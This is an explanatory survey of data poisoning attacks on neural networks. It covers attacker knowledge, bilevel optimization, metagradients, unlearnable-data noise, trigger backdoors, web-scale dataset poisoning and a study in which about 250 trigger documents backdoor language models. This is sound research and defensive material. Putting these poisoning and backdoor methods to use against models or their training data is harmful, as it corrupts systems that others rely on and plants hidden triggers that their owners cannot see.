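# Black-box poisoning attacks on neural networks and their kernel and Gaussian-process surrogates

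## What data poisoning is and what the attacker may know

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves badly. Most research on it concerns neural networks that classify images. Training such a network adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, step by step until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of example images. Anyone who can change some of those examples can influence the weights without access to the network.

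Attackers can poison training data because of the way people collect it. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites the Open Images and Amazon Products datasets, which hold roughly 9 million and 233 million samples scraped from sources that are often unknown. Nobody can inspect collections of that size by hand. Some poisoning is crude and takes no knowledge of the model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists among the real cases Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it. Changes too small for a person to notice are harder for an attacker to find, and attackers usually compute them using one particular network. The attacker often does not have the target network, so one line of research, begun in 2021, uses a mathematical description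 of extremely wide networks instead.

Poisoning differs from the better-known adversarial example, an input that someone alters after training so that the finished model misclassifies it. A classifier divides possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and the border between regions is its decision boundary. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) explain in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that an adversarial example moves the input across the boundary, whereas poisoning moves the boundary past an unchanged input. In their example, an attacker wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The attacker cannot edit the app, so they must poison the detector's training data.

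### What the attacker wants

An availability attack aims to make a model useless to everyone by lowering its accuracy on all clean test data. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, poisoned samples rotate the decision boundary of a street-sign classifier until it mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs. Their survey calls such attacks "indiscriminate", while *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) calls them generalization attacks, because the damaged model fails to generalize from its training pictures to new ones. The damage is hard to hide from a victim who tests the model on clean pictures set aside for that purpose. A dishonest contractor who trains a model for a customer would therefore gain little from such an attack, because the customer would measure the accuracy and reject the model.

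A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs. Feature Collision, an attack from 2018, mostly used altered training pictures of frogs to make a network misclassify one particular picture of an aeroplane. The effect can be very narrow. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the attack with a new random target picture in each trial. It succeeded in 92% of trials, but in only 7% when they mirrored the target picture left to right. A targeted attacker also wants the model to appear to work normally on other inputs. Suciu and colleagues measure the side effects by dividing the poisoned model's performance by that of a cleanly trained one. A targeted attacker wants this ratio to be near 1, while an availability attacker wants it as low as possible.

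A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe a vision system that fails to identify anyone whose shirt has a certain symbol printed on it but works normally on everyone else. The attacker has to act twice, first by poisoning the training data and later by presenting the trigger when the model is in use.

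### Labels and the size of the change

In a dirty-label attack, some training labels are false. For example, the attacker labels a photograph of a stop sign "speed limit", perhaps without changing the image. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the correct label and changes only the image, slightly enough that a human checker would still agree with the label. Yuan and Wu explain that dirty-label attacks are normally easier to construct because the loss (the measure of how far predictions are from labels, which training reduces) depends on both the inputs and the labels, and the attacker can change both. But many attackers can't control the labels. For example, someone who writes a malicious program can submit it to the collection on which a detector trains, but the engineers who run the detector choose its label.

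How slight is slight? Researchers set a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, which is the largest change allowed to any single input value. If $\delta$ is the change to a picture, the usual condition is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where the left side means the largest absolute entry of $\delta$. A common choice is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Image files typically store each of a pixel's three colour values as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps out of 255: a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 3,072 values in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels may move by the full 8 steps at once.

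Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, follow earlier work on adversarial examples in treating changes within 8/255 as invisible to human observers. Larger budgets are also common, and they make the term "clean-label" doubtful. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a picture of an aeroplane that an attack with a budget of 25.5/255 made extremely noisy. Yuan and Wu stay at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but allow 0.1, or 25.5/255, on pictures from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

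The attacker may also be limited in how many training samples they can alter. Papers tend to report this limit as a percentage, which is a poor basis for comparison. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and found that success rates changed with the size of the training set, in no consistent direction.

### What the attacker knows

The victim model is the model someone else trains on the poisoned data. A white-box attacker knows everything about this model, including its architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers) and its weights. In Yuan and Wu's usage, a grey-box attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, and a black-box attacker knows neither.

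White-box knowledge is an odd assumption for a poisoning attack. An attacker might steal the weights of a finished model, but a poisoner acts before the final weights exist, and those weights depend on the poison. Yuan and Wu criticize earlier availability attacks for assuming that the exact weights after training can be known in advance. The assumption makes more sense for fine-tuning, where the victim downloads a pretrained network, keeps most of it fixed and trains only the last layer on new data. If the fixed part is public, the attacker can download it too.

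Knowledge of a victim also comes in separate pieces, which the three levels don't distinguish. These pieces are the architecture, the weights, the rest of the training data, and the training procedure, which includes the optimization method, the loss and any random cropping or flipping of the pictures. An attacker can have one piece and lack another. Suciu and colleagues mention a commercial malware detector that might use a publicly known architecture on data that the company keeps secret. Conversely, a service that publishes a large photo collection could know every picture on which a scraper might train but nothing about the scraper's network. Cinà and colleagues add the test inputs to the list. Some attacks work only if the attacker knows beforehand exactly which picture the model is to misclassify.

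Authors define grey-box and black-box attacks differently. *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, classes everything between white-box and black-box as grey-box. In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), a study of regression models, the grey-box attacker lacks the real training set but has another with the same distribution (the paper's own definition, according to a footnote). In *PACOL* (2023), on models that learn a series of tasks, even the black-box attacker has a sample of data from the task under attack. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) is much stricter, with an attacker who knows nothing about the architecture and sees no training data except the poison. "Black-box" success rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing what data each attacker had.

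### Two senses of "black-box"

The term "black-box" is also ambiguous because it can refer to query attacks or transfer attacks. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the victim's model and uses its outputs to refine the attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker never sees the victim's model and instead trains or chooses a surrogate model. The attacker has full access to the surrogate, computes the poison on it and relies on the poison also working on the victim. Cinà and colleagues note that people call transfer attacks black-box even though the attacker usually knows something, such as enough about the task to collect a similar dataset.

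Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, describe the black-box attacker as someone who typically queries the model. This description fits attacks on finished models better than poisoning, because the victim usually hasn't trained a model yet when the attacker alters the data, so there is nothing to query. Cinà and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most black-box poisoning to that date relied on surrogates and transfer. An attacker can, however, query systems that keep learning while in service. Zhao and colleagues cite PoisonRec, an attack on recommender systems that adjusts its poison according to the system's feedback.

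The attack then depends on transferability, meaning how well a poison computed on one model works on another. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured this in a fine-tuning setting on CIFAR-10. They computed poisons on ResNet-18, a common image network, and tested them on that network and on two architectures the attacker had not seen, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. The targeted attack Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials on ResNet-18 and in an average of 8.5% on the other two. When a poison does transfer, keeping the model secret no longer protects the victim, a point Suciu and colleagues make about attacks in general.

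### Saboteurs and data owners

The obvious user of these methods is a saboteur, who adds altered samples to someone else's training set to harm the model or control some of its answers. But people can also use the same methods to protect their own data. Yuan and Wu consider healthcare and music-streaming services that hold private or copyrighted material and do not want it used to train a mass-surveillance model or a music generator. Huang and colleagues consider someone who posts a selfie. The picture must remain good enough for a social profile, but a network that trains on it should learn nothing useful. Data that an owner has altered for this purpose are called unlearnable. The owner needs clean labels and a small budget, since ordinary users should still be able to use the data as before.

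A data owner who wants altered pictures to contribute little to a model may be satisfied even if the model works well, which a saboteur would count as a failure. Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, left the rest clean and trained a ResNet-18 on the mixture. In one version of the experiment, the network reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% when trained on the clean fifth alone and 94.95% when trained on a fully clean set. The altered pictures therefore added only 2.55 percentage points.

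In a test closer to real use, they altered the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition training set that also contained 10,525 other people. The resulting model recognized clean photographs of the 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. The protection was incomplete, because the model still did well at judging whether two photographs of the 50 showed the same person. It had learned from the unaltered faces what distinguishes one face from another.

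A saboteur may pick one company and find out what it can about that company's system, but a data owner has little way of knowing the victim model. The owner publishes to everyone, and any number of strangers may later copy the data and train networks of their own choosing, possibly of a design that did not exist when the data was uploaded. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the owner adds the noise once, cannot revise it afterwards, has no influence on training and does not see the full dataset that will include the pictures. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) concludes that the perturbations must be effective against any model. This is difficult because choosing a good perturbation is a bilevel problem, an optimization over the data with the training of a model inside it, so the owner has to assume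 some model. The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack (NTGA) of Yuan and Wu uses a description of infinitely wide networks for that purpose.

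## Why crafted poisons usually depend on a known model

An attacker who has chosen a model must still calculate how training on the poisoned data will affect it. For a deep network, this takes a great deal of computation.

### The bilevel problem

For a clean-label availability attack, Yuan and Wu write the attacker's task as two nested optimization problems. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker wants

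$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal T}\; L\big(f(X_v;\theta^*(\delta)),\,Y_v\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\, L\big(f(X+\delta;\theta),\,Y\big).$$

Here $X$ holds the training pictures, one per row, and $Y$ holds their labels. $X_v$ and $Y_v$ are a validation set of clean pictures that stand in for the test data, which the attacker usually doesn't have. The network $f$, with weights $\theta$, turns pictures into predictions, and $L$ is the loss. $\delta$ holds the changes to all the training pictures, and $\mathcal T$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example those within the budget $\epsilon$. If the attacker can alter only some of the pictures, the other rows of $\delta$ are zero.

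The condition on the right is the inner problem, in which training $f$ on the altered pictures gives the weights $\theta^*(\delta)$. The maximization on the left is the outer problem, in which the attacker looks for the $\delta$ whose resulting weights do worst on the clean validation pictures.

Some attackers add new samples instead of altering existing ones. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) study this version in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, where the inner problem is to train on the clean and poisoned samples combined. They treat the attack as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best response. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the victim follows by training.

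Giving both players the same loss, so that the attacker maximizes what the victim minimizes, would be much simpler, but the attacker can then succeed by adding pictures that are hard to fit, even if the model still does well on clean ones. Lu and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with poison amounting to 3% of the training set. Against a small convolutional network (a common type for images), the simplified attack raised accuracy by 0.42 percentage points, while the full version lowered it by 1.11 points.

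### Differentiating through training

Attackers usually tackle the outer problem by gradient ascent. They compute how the validation loss responds to each pixel of $\delta$, move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any change that exceeds the budget. The trouble is that $\delta$ does not appear in the validation loss directly. If the weights stay fixed, editing a training picture has no effect on the predictions for validation pictures, and the gradient is zero. All of the influence passes through the trained weights. Writing $L_v$ for the validation loss, the chain rule gives

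$$\frac{dL_v}{d\delta}=\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial\theta^*}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\delta}.$$

Any deep-learning library can compute $\partial L_v/\partial\theta^*$. The factor $d\theta^*/d\delta$ is harder to compute because it describes how each trained weight would shift if one pixel value in one training picture changed slightly and the victim retrained from scratch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 values each, or about 154 million values, so the full table of derivatives for a network with a million weights would have about $1.5\times10^{14}$ entries. The attacker needs only the product of the two factors, which has one number per pixel value, but still needs a way to obtain it.

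Suppose the victim trains by gradient descent with step size $\eta$, and write $L(\theta,\delta)$ for the training loss on the altered pictures. Step $t$ is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,\delta),$$

and differentiating both sides with respect to $\delta$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\delta}=(I-\eta H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{d\delta}-\eta M_t.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $H_t$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights), and $M_t$ is the matrix of mixed second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights and the pixels. A pixel influences each step directly through $M_t$ and indirectly through its effect on the weights in earlier steps. Training for ten thousand steps produces a chain of ten thousand such equations.

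One way to get the gradient is to unroll the training, which means treating the entire run as one long calculation and differentiating it backwards from the end. This gives the exact gradient for that run but takes a lot of memory, because automatic differentiation stores intermediate results on the way forward for use on the way back. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, put the storage for a naive version at terabytes, even for a toy case like MNIST. Another version uses less memory by storing only the weights and optimizer state after each step and recalculating the rest. For a network with a billion weights at four bytes each, storing the weights alone over 10,000 steps would still take 40 terabytes.

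An attacker can save memory by unrolling only a few training steps. But Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) point out in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* that short unrolling biases the gradient, because it ignores the data's effect on all the other steps. Another idea is to run training in reverse, recovering each earlier state from the later one instead of storing it. Engstrom and colleagues note that even plain stochastic gradient descent is not reversible, and that reversible methods have problems with numerical precision.

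Implicit differentiation avoids the path altogether and looks only at where training ends. At a minimum of the training loss, another step changes nothing, so the derivative should also be the same before and after the step. Setting the two derivatives equal in the equation above gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\delta}=-H^{-1}M,$$

with $H$ and $M$ taken at the trained weights. The implicit function theorem gives the same formula. No record of the training run is necessary, but the formula contains the inverse of the Hessian. For a million weights the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, which would fill four terabytes before anyone tried to invert it.

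In practice, researchers solve the linear system $Hv=b$ without writing out the Hessian $H$, where $b$ is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights. They use an iterative method such as conjugate gradient, which multiplies $H$ by a vector at each iteration. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. The formula requires that the Hessian be invertible and that training has reached a minimum, but Liao and colleagues observe that people rarely train neural networks that far. The loss also tends to curve steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, so stopping the iterations early gives a poor answer. Some methods replace $H$ with the identity matrix, which discards all information about the curvature.

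Liao and colleagues replace the Hessian with KFAC, an approximation of the curvature that Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 for training neural networks. KFAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two small matrices. For a layer of 512 by 512 weights, it stores about 524,000 numbers instead of 69 billion. Liao and colleagues applied the method to networks as large as BERT, a language model, and got better results than with unrolling. The gradient is still approximate because the method ignores interactions between layers.

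### Why convex models escape

A loss that is convex in the weights is shaped like a bowl, possibly with a flat bottom, so any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum. For models with such a loss, the attacker can replace the instruction "train until the loss is as low as possible" with an equation that sets the gradient to zero.

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, do this for a model that computes the probability of a class from a weighted sum of the input's features. Let $X$ now contain both the clean and the poisoned rows, $y$ their labels (0 or 1), $\beta$ the weights, $m_\beta(X)$ the predicted probabilities and $\lambda>0$ the strength of a penalty on large weights. Training ends exactly where

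$$X^\top\big(m_\beta(X)-y\big)+2\lambda\beta=0.$$

The penalty ensures that exactly one $\beta$ satisfies this equation for any given dataset. The nested problem therefore becomes a single constrained problem. The attacker chooses the poisoned features and $\beta$ together to maximize the loss on the clean data while satisfying the equation, and does not need to differentiate through training steps. The penalty also keeps the Hessian invertible, so the implicit formula can be used.

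Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used the stationarity trick in 2012 against support vector machines, which are convex classifiers. According to Lu and colleagues, the attack differentiates the trained classifier's optimality conditions, called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend "the gradient is zero" to problems with constraints. This gives the inverse-Hessian formula for a single poisoned point, and the attack then moves that point in the direction that raises the validation loss.

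In 2015, Mei and Zhu started from the weights they wanted the victim model to learn and looked for the smallest change to the training set that would produce them. According to Costa and colleagues, Mei and Zhu tested the logistic-regression version on only one dataset, Spambase, where training on the poisoned data gave weights close to artificial targets.

A convex training problem makes the gradient easy to compute, but the outer problem of choosing the best poison is still hard. The poisoned features and the weights multiply each other in the stationarity equation, so the combined problem is not convex, and gradient ascent can get stuck at a poison that is only locally optimal. Costa and colleagues found attacks that lowered performance on most of their eight datasets, but had difficulty certifying that any of them was optimal. Optimality matters less to an attacker, who only needs the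 poison to do enough damage.

For deep networks, the trick fails earlier. The gradient of a network's training loss can be zero at saddle points and poor local minima as well as at good minima, so the equation no longer determines which weights the victim will reach. An attacker who solves for data and weights together might settle on weights that perform terribly on clean pictures but that no training run would find. Even among good minima, the outcome depends on the random initial weights and the order of the pictures, so $\theta^*(\delta)$ isn't a function of the data alone. The Hessian may not be invertible either. Lu and colleagues cite Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), who showed that influence functions, which use the same inverse Hessian to estimate the effect of a training sample, are inaccurate for neural networks.

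Lu, Kamath and Yu nevertheless tried a version of the stationarity approach on deep networks in a later attack, Gradient Cancelling. It first finds weights that perform badly, then looks for poison that makes those weights a minimum of the training loss. When Engstrom and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 and required poisoned images to have valid colour values, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They attribute the larger drop in the original report to its not having this requirement.

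### Workarounds for deep networks

Attacks on deep networks either approximate how the data affects the trained weights or replace the bilevel problem with an easier one. Either way, the attacker has to choose a network to use for the computation.

Back-gradient optimization, an unrolling method that Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues introduced in 2017, stops the inner training after a limited number of gradient steps and differentiates through those steps. Yuan and Wu group it with attacks that assume the victim's final weights are known and fixed. Lu and colleagues instead describe the weights as responding to the poison, and the attacker as knowing the training data, the architecture and the training procedure. Under either description, the attacker needs to know a lot about the victim. The attack also produces poisoned samples one at a time, which is manageable for the 1,000 training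 samples in the original experiments but very slow for a full dataset.

Lu and colleagues designed an attack, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), to fix this. It alternates between 20 ordinary training steps for the victim's network and one step for the attacker, which uses the implicit formula and handles the inverse Hessian with conjugate gradient. The attacker optimizes the weights of a second network that turns clean pictures into poisoned ones, rather than the poisoned pictures themselves. The time this takes does not grow with the number of poisoned pictures. The labels stay correct and the results look much like the originals, though the attack sets no explicit limit on the size of the changes.

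The retraining steps were essential. When Lu and colleagues left them out, so that the victim's network never responded to the poison, the accuracy of a three-layer network fell by only 0.02 points, compared with 1.50 with them. In their comparison on MNIST with 3% poison, deep networks were also much harder to poison than a convex model.

| Victim model | Clean accuracy | Back-gradient: drop in points | Back-gradient: hours | TGDA: drop in points | TGDA: hours |
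|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.53 | 27 | 2.79 | 1.1 |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.37 | 239 | 1.50 | 15 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.09 | 2,153 | 1.11 | 75 |

Back-gradient optimization used about three months of computing time against the convolutional network and had almost no effect. TGDA did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, lowering a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%, but this took 162 hours on eight GPUs. Both attacks assume the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure.

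DeepConfuse, which Feng and colleagues published in 2019, also uses one network to generate the noise and another to stand in for the victim. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, training alternates between gradient steps that fit the classifier to the perturbed pictures and gradient steps that update the generator to raise the classifier's loss on clean pictures. Yuan and Wu say this method keeps the link between the noise and the trained weights, but they warn that two networks training against each other may fail to converge. They also classify it as a white-box attack. Feng and colleagues did test their noise on other models, but the method's design does not account for unknown victim weights.

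The Return Favor Attack (RFA), by Chan-Hon-Tong (2019), cuts that link. The attacker first trains a network to do as badly as possible on the validation set, which gives a fixed set of weights $\hat\theta$. Then the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(X+\delta;\hat\theta),\,Y\big),$$

so that the bad network appears to fit the altered training pictures well. This is an ordinary optimization problem, since $\hat\theta$ no longer depends on $\delta$. The hope is that the victim's training will be drawn towards $\hat\theta$ because it fits the data. But many other weights may fit the altered pictures equally well, and a victim who starts from different random weights has no particular reason to end up at $\hat\theta$. If the victim uses another architecture, $\hat\theta$ is not even a possible outcome.

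Error-minimizing noise is the method that Huang, Ma and colleagues used to make unlearnable data. Its objective has the same sign at both levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f(X+\delta;\theta),\,Y\big).$$

The data owner trains a network for a few steps, adjusts the noise on every picture to reduce the network's loss further, and repeats both steps. Eventually the loss is close to zero, and the network has almost nothing left to learn from the pictures themselves. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a strong correlation between the noise and the labels, which the network learns instead. The calculation doesn't use the validation loss or require differentiating through training.

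Error-minimizing noise works only if it covers nearly all the training data. When Lu and colleagues added it to every training picture in CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached only 19.93% accuracy. When they used the same noise as 3% poison alongside clean pictures, accuracy fell by only 0.19 points. A network can learn from the clean pictures what it doesn't learn from the noisy ones, so the method suits data owners much better than attackers.

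Error-maximizing noise, which Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues proposed in 2021, pushes the loss the other way. They train a network on clean data, freeze its weights at $\theta_c$ and solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f(X+\delta;\theta_c),\,Y\big).$$

The altered pictures are adversarial examples against the frozen network, and they serve as training data with their correct labels still attached. The attacker needs one trained network and no inner training loop. Oddly, lowering the training loss and raising it both produce effective poisons. Because the two objectives are opposites, they can't both approximate the bilevel problem well, so at least one must work because of some other property of the noise.

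The methods that avoid differentiating through training still depend on a particular network. A data owner fits error-minimizing noise to a network they trained themselves, and error-maximizing noise exploits the weaknesses of one frozen classifier. Neither method requires the victim's weights, but both require the victim's network to react to the noise much as the network used to make it did.

### Exact gradients at scale

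Yuan and Wu wrote in 2021 that gradients through training can easily become intractable, but Engstrom and colleagues have since developed an algorithm, REPLAY, that computes them exactly. They call these gradients metagradients, meaning gradients of a trained model's performance with respect to choices made before training, such as the training data. They report using REPLAY for models with billions of weights and thousands of training steps.

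REPLAY saves memory by storing the state of training at only a few points. When the backward calculation needs a state that wasn't stored, REPLAY reruns training from the nearest saved point before it. Each rerun must be identical, with the same order of pictures and the same random choices. With $T$ training steps and a constant $k$ that the user picks, the storage grows as $k\log_k T$ and the algorithm runs the training $1+\log_k T$ times. For 1,024 steps and $k=2$, it keeps roughly 20 states instead of 1,024 but runs the training 11 times. The backward calculation adds to this, so each metagradient still takes much more computation than training once.

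Engstrom and colleagues found that, for standard training procedures, even exact metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. The final loss is such a jagged function of the training data that its slope at one point poorly predicts the effect of a small but finite step. They therefore changed the training procedure to make this function smoother. Among other changes, they averaged neighbouring values where the original network took the maximum, and divided the last layer's output by ten.

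In one experiment, an attacker replaced 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, or 2.5%. Accuracy fell from about 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network achieves on clean data. Each step of the attack trained a new network from fresh random weights on a reshuffled training set, so the poison did not depend on one particular set of weights. The same poison still worked after a modest change to the victim, lowering accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% under the corresponding standard procedure, which lacks the smoothing changes.

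This result is the strongest evidence here that the bilevel problem is tractable for deep networks. However, the attacker in the experiment has the complete training set and a function that maps any training set to the victim's weights, so it effectively knows the victim's learning algorithm. The poison is also loosely constrained, since pixels may take any valid value and the attack optimizes the labels as well as the images. This freedom suits a saboteur better than a data owner, although Engstrom and colleagues mention protecting data from unauthorized training as a possible use of metagradients.

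*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) extends the idea to language models. It uses metagradients to score individual training examples, then rewards a text generator for writing examples that score well. The aim is to give whatever model trains on the text a chosen property, desirable or not. Some of the experiments computed metagradients through several training steps, but those with a larger target model used only one. The data produced the intended property when the metagradient calculation assumed Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. It failed to do so when the calculation assumed stochastic gradient descent, even if the target model later trained with Adam. An attacker who can compute the gradient may therefore still fail by modelling the training procedure badly.

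### Computing the gradient and choosing the model

Yuan and Wu list two obstacles. The attacker must solve the bilevel problem efficiently for a non-convex model, and that model must represent the unknown networks on which the poison has to work. Making the gradient easier to compute does not automatically help the attacker choose a representative model. The gradient for logistic regression has been easy to compute since the early attacks, yet poison that Lu and colleagues computed on logistic regression lowered the accuracy of their convolutional network by only 0.27 points. REPLAY computes the exact gradient for deep networks, but the attacker still has to supply the training procedure that it differentiates.

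Many researchers assume that the attacker knows the victim's model. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), the attacker knows the clean training data, the architecture, the training scheme and the test picture to attack. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many poisoning papers assume a known training procedure, which allows the attacker to try out a poison before using it. This assumption is reasonable for measuring how bad an attack could be, and for victims who follow a public training recipe, but it does not help an owner who publishes data for strangers to copy. Yuan and Wu try to overcome both obstacles at once by replacing the single network with the average behaviour of infinitely wide ones, whose predictions after training have a formula that contains no weights.

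## How rare black-box poisoning really is

Yuan and Wu present NTGA as, to the best of their knowledge, the first clean-label, black-box availability attack on deep networks. Hapuarachchi and Xiong agree in their 2026 review, and also call black-box data poisoning as a whole "a rarely explored area". The claim that NTGA was first concerns one combination of goal, labels and knowledge, and it mostly holds up. The broader claim is hard to accept because some of the best-known poisoning attacks use no model.

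### The review's taxonomy

Hapuarachchi and Xiong classify attacks on neural networks by when they happen, whether the attacker changes labels, and what the attacker knows. They divide poisoning into integrity attacks, which include targeted and backdoor attacks, and availability attacks, which they call generalization attacks. They count black-box backdoors and label noise as integrity attacks. They name two black-box availability attacks, the Poisonous Label Attack, which uses false labels, and NTGA, which uses correct ones. They do not count the other availability attacks they discuss, such as error-minimizing noise, as black-box, because each starts from a predetermined model.

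Some of these placements are questionable. Randomly flipping labels damages a model's performance overall rather than on chosen inputs, so label noise looks more like an availability attack. The review also says that MetaPoison, a targeted attack from 2020, is not black-box, yet it later recommends measuring transferability with MetaPoison's test on a commercial service that hides the victim's architecture and training from its users.

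### Attacks that need no model

Label flipping is the simplest case. Suppose an attacker gives a share $p$ of the training samples a wrong label, chosen at random from the other classes, and there are $c$ classes in all. Among pictures of cats, a share $1-p$ keep the label "cat", and each wrong label gets a share $p/(c-1)$. The correct label remains the most common one as long as

$$p < 1-\frac{1}{c},$$

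which is 90% for ten classes. A model that learned only the most common label for each kind of picture would be unharmed until then. Real networks also memorize individual wrong labels and lose accuracy sooner, but random flipping is still a wasteful attack, and it is no use to a data owner, who needs correct labels.

Backdoors with a fixed trigger are far more efficient. The attacker puts the same pattern on a few training pictures and labels them all as a chosen class. Almost any classifier will learn that the pattern predicts the label, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the victim's decision boundary lies or compute a gradient. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* reports success rates above 90% with a small number of poisoned samples, for an attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the clean training data. It also reports that the method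 works with physical objects as triggers, and that none of the defences tested could detect and remove the poison.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is a less clear example, although people often cite the two papers together. In its scenario, a customer pays a contractor to train a network, and the contractor is the attacker. The demonstrations include classifiers of handwritten digits and US street signs. The trigger doesn't depend on the network, but an attacker who trains the victim's model knows everything about it. The paper therefore shows that a simple poison can work, but not that it works on a network the attacker doesn't know.

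A black-box attacker also has to get the poison into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to guarantee this for datasets collected from the web and examines whether they would work on ten popular ones. Some of these datasets are essentially lists of web addresses, so whoever controls an address can change the picture after the list is published. Others are built from snapshots of pages that anyone can edit, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before the snapshot. Neither method requires information about the network that will train on the data. When the paper was written, its researchers knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset. They supplied patches that let the most popular download tool check whether files had changed.

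In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, so that the finished model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker could therefore prepare this poison without knowing the size of the model or the dataset. However, the behaviour was very simple, and the result may not extend to more complicated backdoors.

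### Clean-label attacks on unknown models

The attacks above use false labels, except those on language models, where there are no separate labels to falsify. Targeted attacks with correct labels are harder to make without a model, but researchers had built several against unknown victim models before NTGA.

Most image networks consist of a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer that picks a class from those features. Feature Collision alters a training picture until its features match those of the target picture, but the match is usually lost in another network because that network computes different features. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) start from this weakness in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*.

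Their attack, Convex Polytope, instead surrounds the target with several poisons. Let $x_1,\dots,x_k$ be poisoned pictures from one class, for example ships, and let $x_t$ be the target. If

$$\phi(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,\phi(x_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j=1,$$

then every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" also labels the target "ship". This is because the region that a linear classifier assigns to a class is convex, so it contains every weighted average of the points in it. The weights $c_j$ may differ from one network to another. The target only has to fall somewhere among the poisons in the victim's feature space, or close to them, which is much easier to arrange on an unknown network than an exact match.

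In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, the victim took a network pretrained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained only its last layer on 500 more. The attacker altered five of the 500 (1%), with a generous perturbation budget of 0.1, to make the network classify one particular frog image as a ship. Zhu and colleagues repeated this for 50 frog images. They computed the poisons on 18 surrogate networks with six architectures, and tested them on victim networks that included two other architectures. Convex Polytope succeeded in around half the trials or more on most victim networks, while Feature Collision never exceeded 50%.

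The attacker in that experiment still knew a lot, because the surrogates had trained on the same 48,000 pictures as the victim. In a separate test with no pictures in common, the poisons still transferred, though better to large networks than to small ones. The basic attack almost never succeeded against victims that retrained the whole network. A version that surrounds the target at several layers raised success above 60% on architectures among the surrogates, but transfer to GoogLeNet, which is unlike any of them, remained very difficult. The number of surrogates probably matters too, since the related attack Bullseye Polytope transferred poorly when Schwarzschild and colleagues computed it on a single network.

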